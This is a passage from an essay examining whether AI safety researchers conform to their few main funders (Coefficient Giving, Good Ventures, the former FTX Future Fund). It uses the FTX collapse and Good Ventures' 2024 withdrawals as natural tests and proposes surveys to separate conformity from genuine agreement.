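Coefficient Giving agrees with Lewars that the field needs more funders, conceding that funding is concentrated in itself and Good Ventures and that others could correct their blind spots. It claims it can usually point new donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures declines some good opportunities. This only partly answers Lewars, because Coefficient is inviting donors to choose their grants with its help. However, it also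 directs them to Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise donors independently.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field briefly had a second large funder. The FTX Future Fund began making grants in early 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Moskovitz later wrote that it had felt as though "plurality was happening" while FTX was there.

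FTX's collapse is a useful test because it was unrelated to the quality of anyone's research. If dependence on Open Philanthropy made researchers conform, they should have chosen a wider range of topics while FTX offered an alternative. After the collapse, researchers who had relied on FTX should have moved towards Open Philanthropy's priorities more than similar researchers who had not.

No one seems to have made this comparison, and it would be difficult. The fund lasted less than a year, which is shorter than many research projects. The collapse also reduced total funding, so some unusual projects would have ended even if nobody had changed their views. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which gave everyone in the field a good reason to pay more attention to language models. The two funders were also not very independent of each other, since Nick Beckstead, who led the Future Fund,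 had worked at Open Philanthropy.

FTX's collapse is better evidence of how vulnerable grantees are. Lewars notes that it was very damaging even though FTX provided a fairly small part of the funding. Coefficient's withdrawal would presumably do much more harm, unless other donors had enough warning to respond.

### Good Ventures' withdrawals

On 14 June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some smaller topics, which accounted for less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff, and said the exits did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

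Good Ventures would not fund some work that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, such as research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration (Berger, 2024, *An update from Good Ventures*). Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, called its heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Moskovitz said in the discussion of the update that he thought the excluded work was valuable in expectation, but he feared that research on digital minds would lead people to think that worries about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious.

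Other funders replaced only part of the money. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied several of the affected topics, found a foundation to support its work on insect welfare through 2026. Its projects on wild animals and other invertebrates had no secure funding. It raised some money for its work on digital minds but received no long-term commitments. This supports the claim that grantees can't easily replace their main funder, even when the sums are small by that funder's standards.

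The reasons for the withdrawal make it a better test of conformity than the FTX collapse. Good Ventures presented no new evidence against the work, so researchers had no scientific reason to abandon it. If people with secure salaries, such as tenured philosophers, also stopped writing about digital minds after June 2024, they were probably responding to the funder's signal. If only people who had lost their grants stopped, the cause was more likely a lack of money.

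Good Ventures then partly reversed the decision, and by October 2025 it was again willing to consider grants for research on digital minds and for a wider range of conservative policy work. Researchers could check whether interest in digital minds rose again once grants were possible again. Public interest in the question also changed over those sixteen months, so they would need to compare digital minds with a related topic that Good Ventures had never funded or excluded.

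However, the withdrawals mostly affected animal welfare and other topics outside mainstream alignment research. People who study how to control AI systems kept their main funder throughout, so even a clear effect on digital minds research would be indirect evidence about them.

### Narrower than journals would make it

Even if the first four steps are right, dependence on a few funders might leave the field broader than the pressure to publish would. Journals and conferences follow fashions too, and a reviewer may reject speculative theory that a philanthropist would fund. The funders also supported alignment research when few universities took it seriously. Coefficient Giving says that in 2019 it made a first grant of $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains cohorts of around 100 and reports that more than 80%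 of its alumni work full-time in AI safety.

Researchers do have more places to publish than places to apply for money. If each of five journals independently had a 10% chance of accepting an unusual paper, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would accept it. A single funder with the same taste would have only a 10% chance of supporting the idea. But researchers must do the work before they can submit a paper, and they may be unable to do it without a salary or a grant.

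The pressure to publish mainly discourages projects that may produce no results, while a funder with strong views discourages projects that it expects to be wrong or irrelevant. Such a funder may be very willing to take risks on ideas it likes, such as by committing $160 million to a new alignment organisation. Researchers can therefore conform to their funders' views and still take many scientific risks, although their projects may all fail together if they share a mistaken assumption.

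Many alignment researchers face both pressures, because they hold philanthropic grants at universities. Others choose topics that will interest AI companies, because they hope to work at one. A student who moves from theory to testing language models might be responding to Coefficient's call for proposals, a conference, a future employer or the evidence. Nobody seems to have compared the range of topics in philanthropically funded alignment research with the range in research funded by universities or companies.

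### Separating conformity from agreement

A field that agrees with its main funder for good reasons would have the same grant totals as one that conforms, so better figures on grants wouldn't settle the question. The most useful new information would be what researchers believe when nobody is judging them. An independent group could run an anonymous survey asking researchers how they rank the main approaches to alignment, which they would pursue with five years of unrestricted money, and what they think Coefficient's staff believe. It could then compare each person's answers with what they work on.

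A survey could ask grantees what they would work on with unrestricted money. If 70% work on the funder's favourite approach and 70% would still choose it, there is little sign that they are adapting. If only 45% would, at least a quarter of all grantees have probably adjusted their plans to suit someone else. The survey would also have to ask whose preferences they were following, because the pressure might come from a university or a future employer. It should include people who left the field or never received a grant, since the funder may already have filtered out those who disagree.

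Coefficient also holds data that outsiders can't see. Its 2025 call began with 300-word descriptions, so Coefficient should have a record of what applicants wanted to do before they wrote full proposals. Researchers could compare these descriptions with each applicant's previous work, full proposal and later research, for both successful and unsuccessful applicants. Differences between the previous work and the description might show that applicants adapted to the published list. Changes between the description and the full proposal could show the influence of staff, though staff may simply have given good advice.

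The staff could also record their own views of each approach before reading the applications, which would make it easier to tell selection from adaptation. Adaptation would be the better explanation if successful applicants moved towards the list only after it was published, while similar researchers with secure outside income did not. To detect silence, the survey could ask grantees whether they had decided not to publish what they knew about a serious flaw in work their funder favoured.
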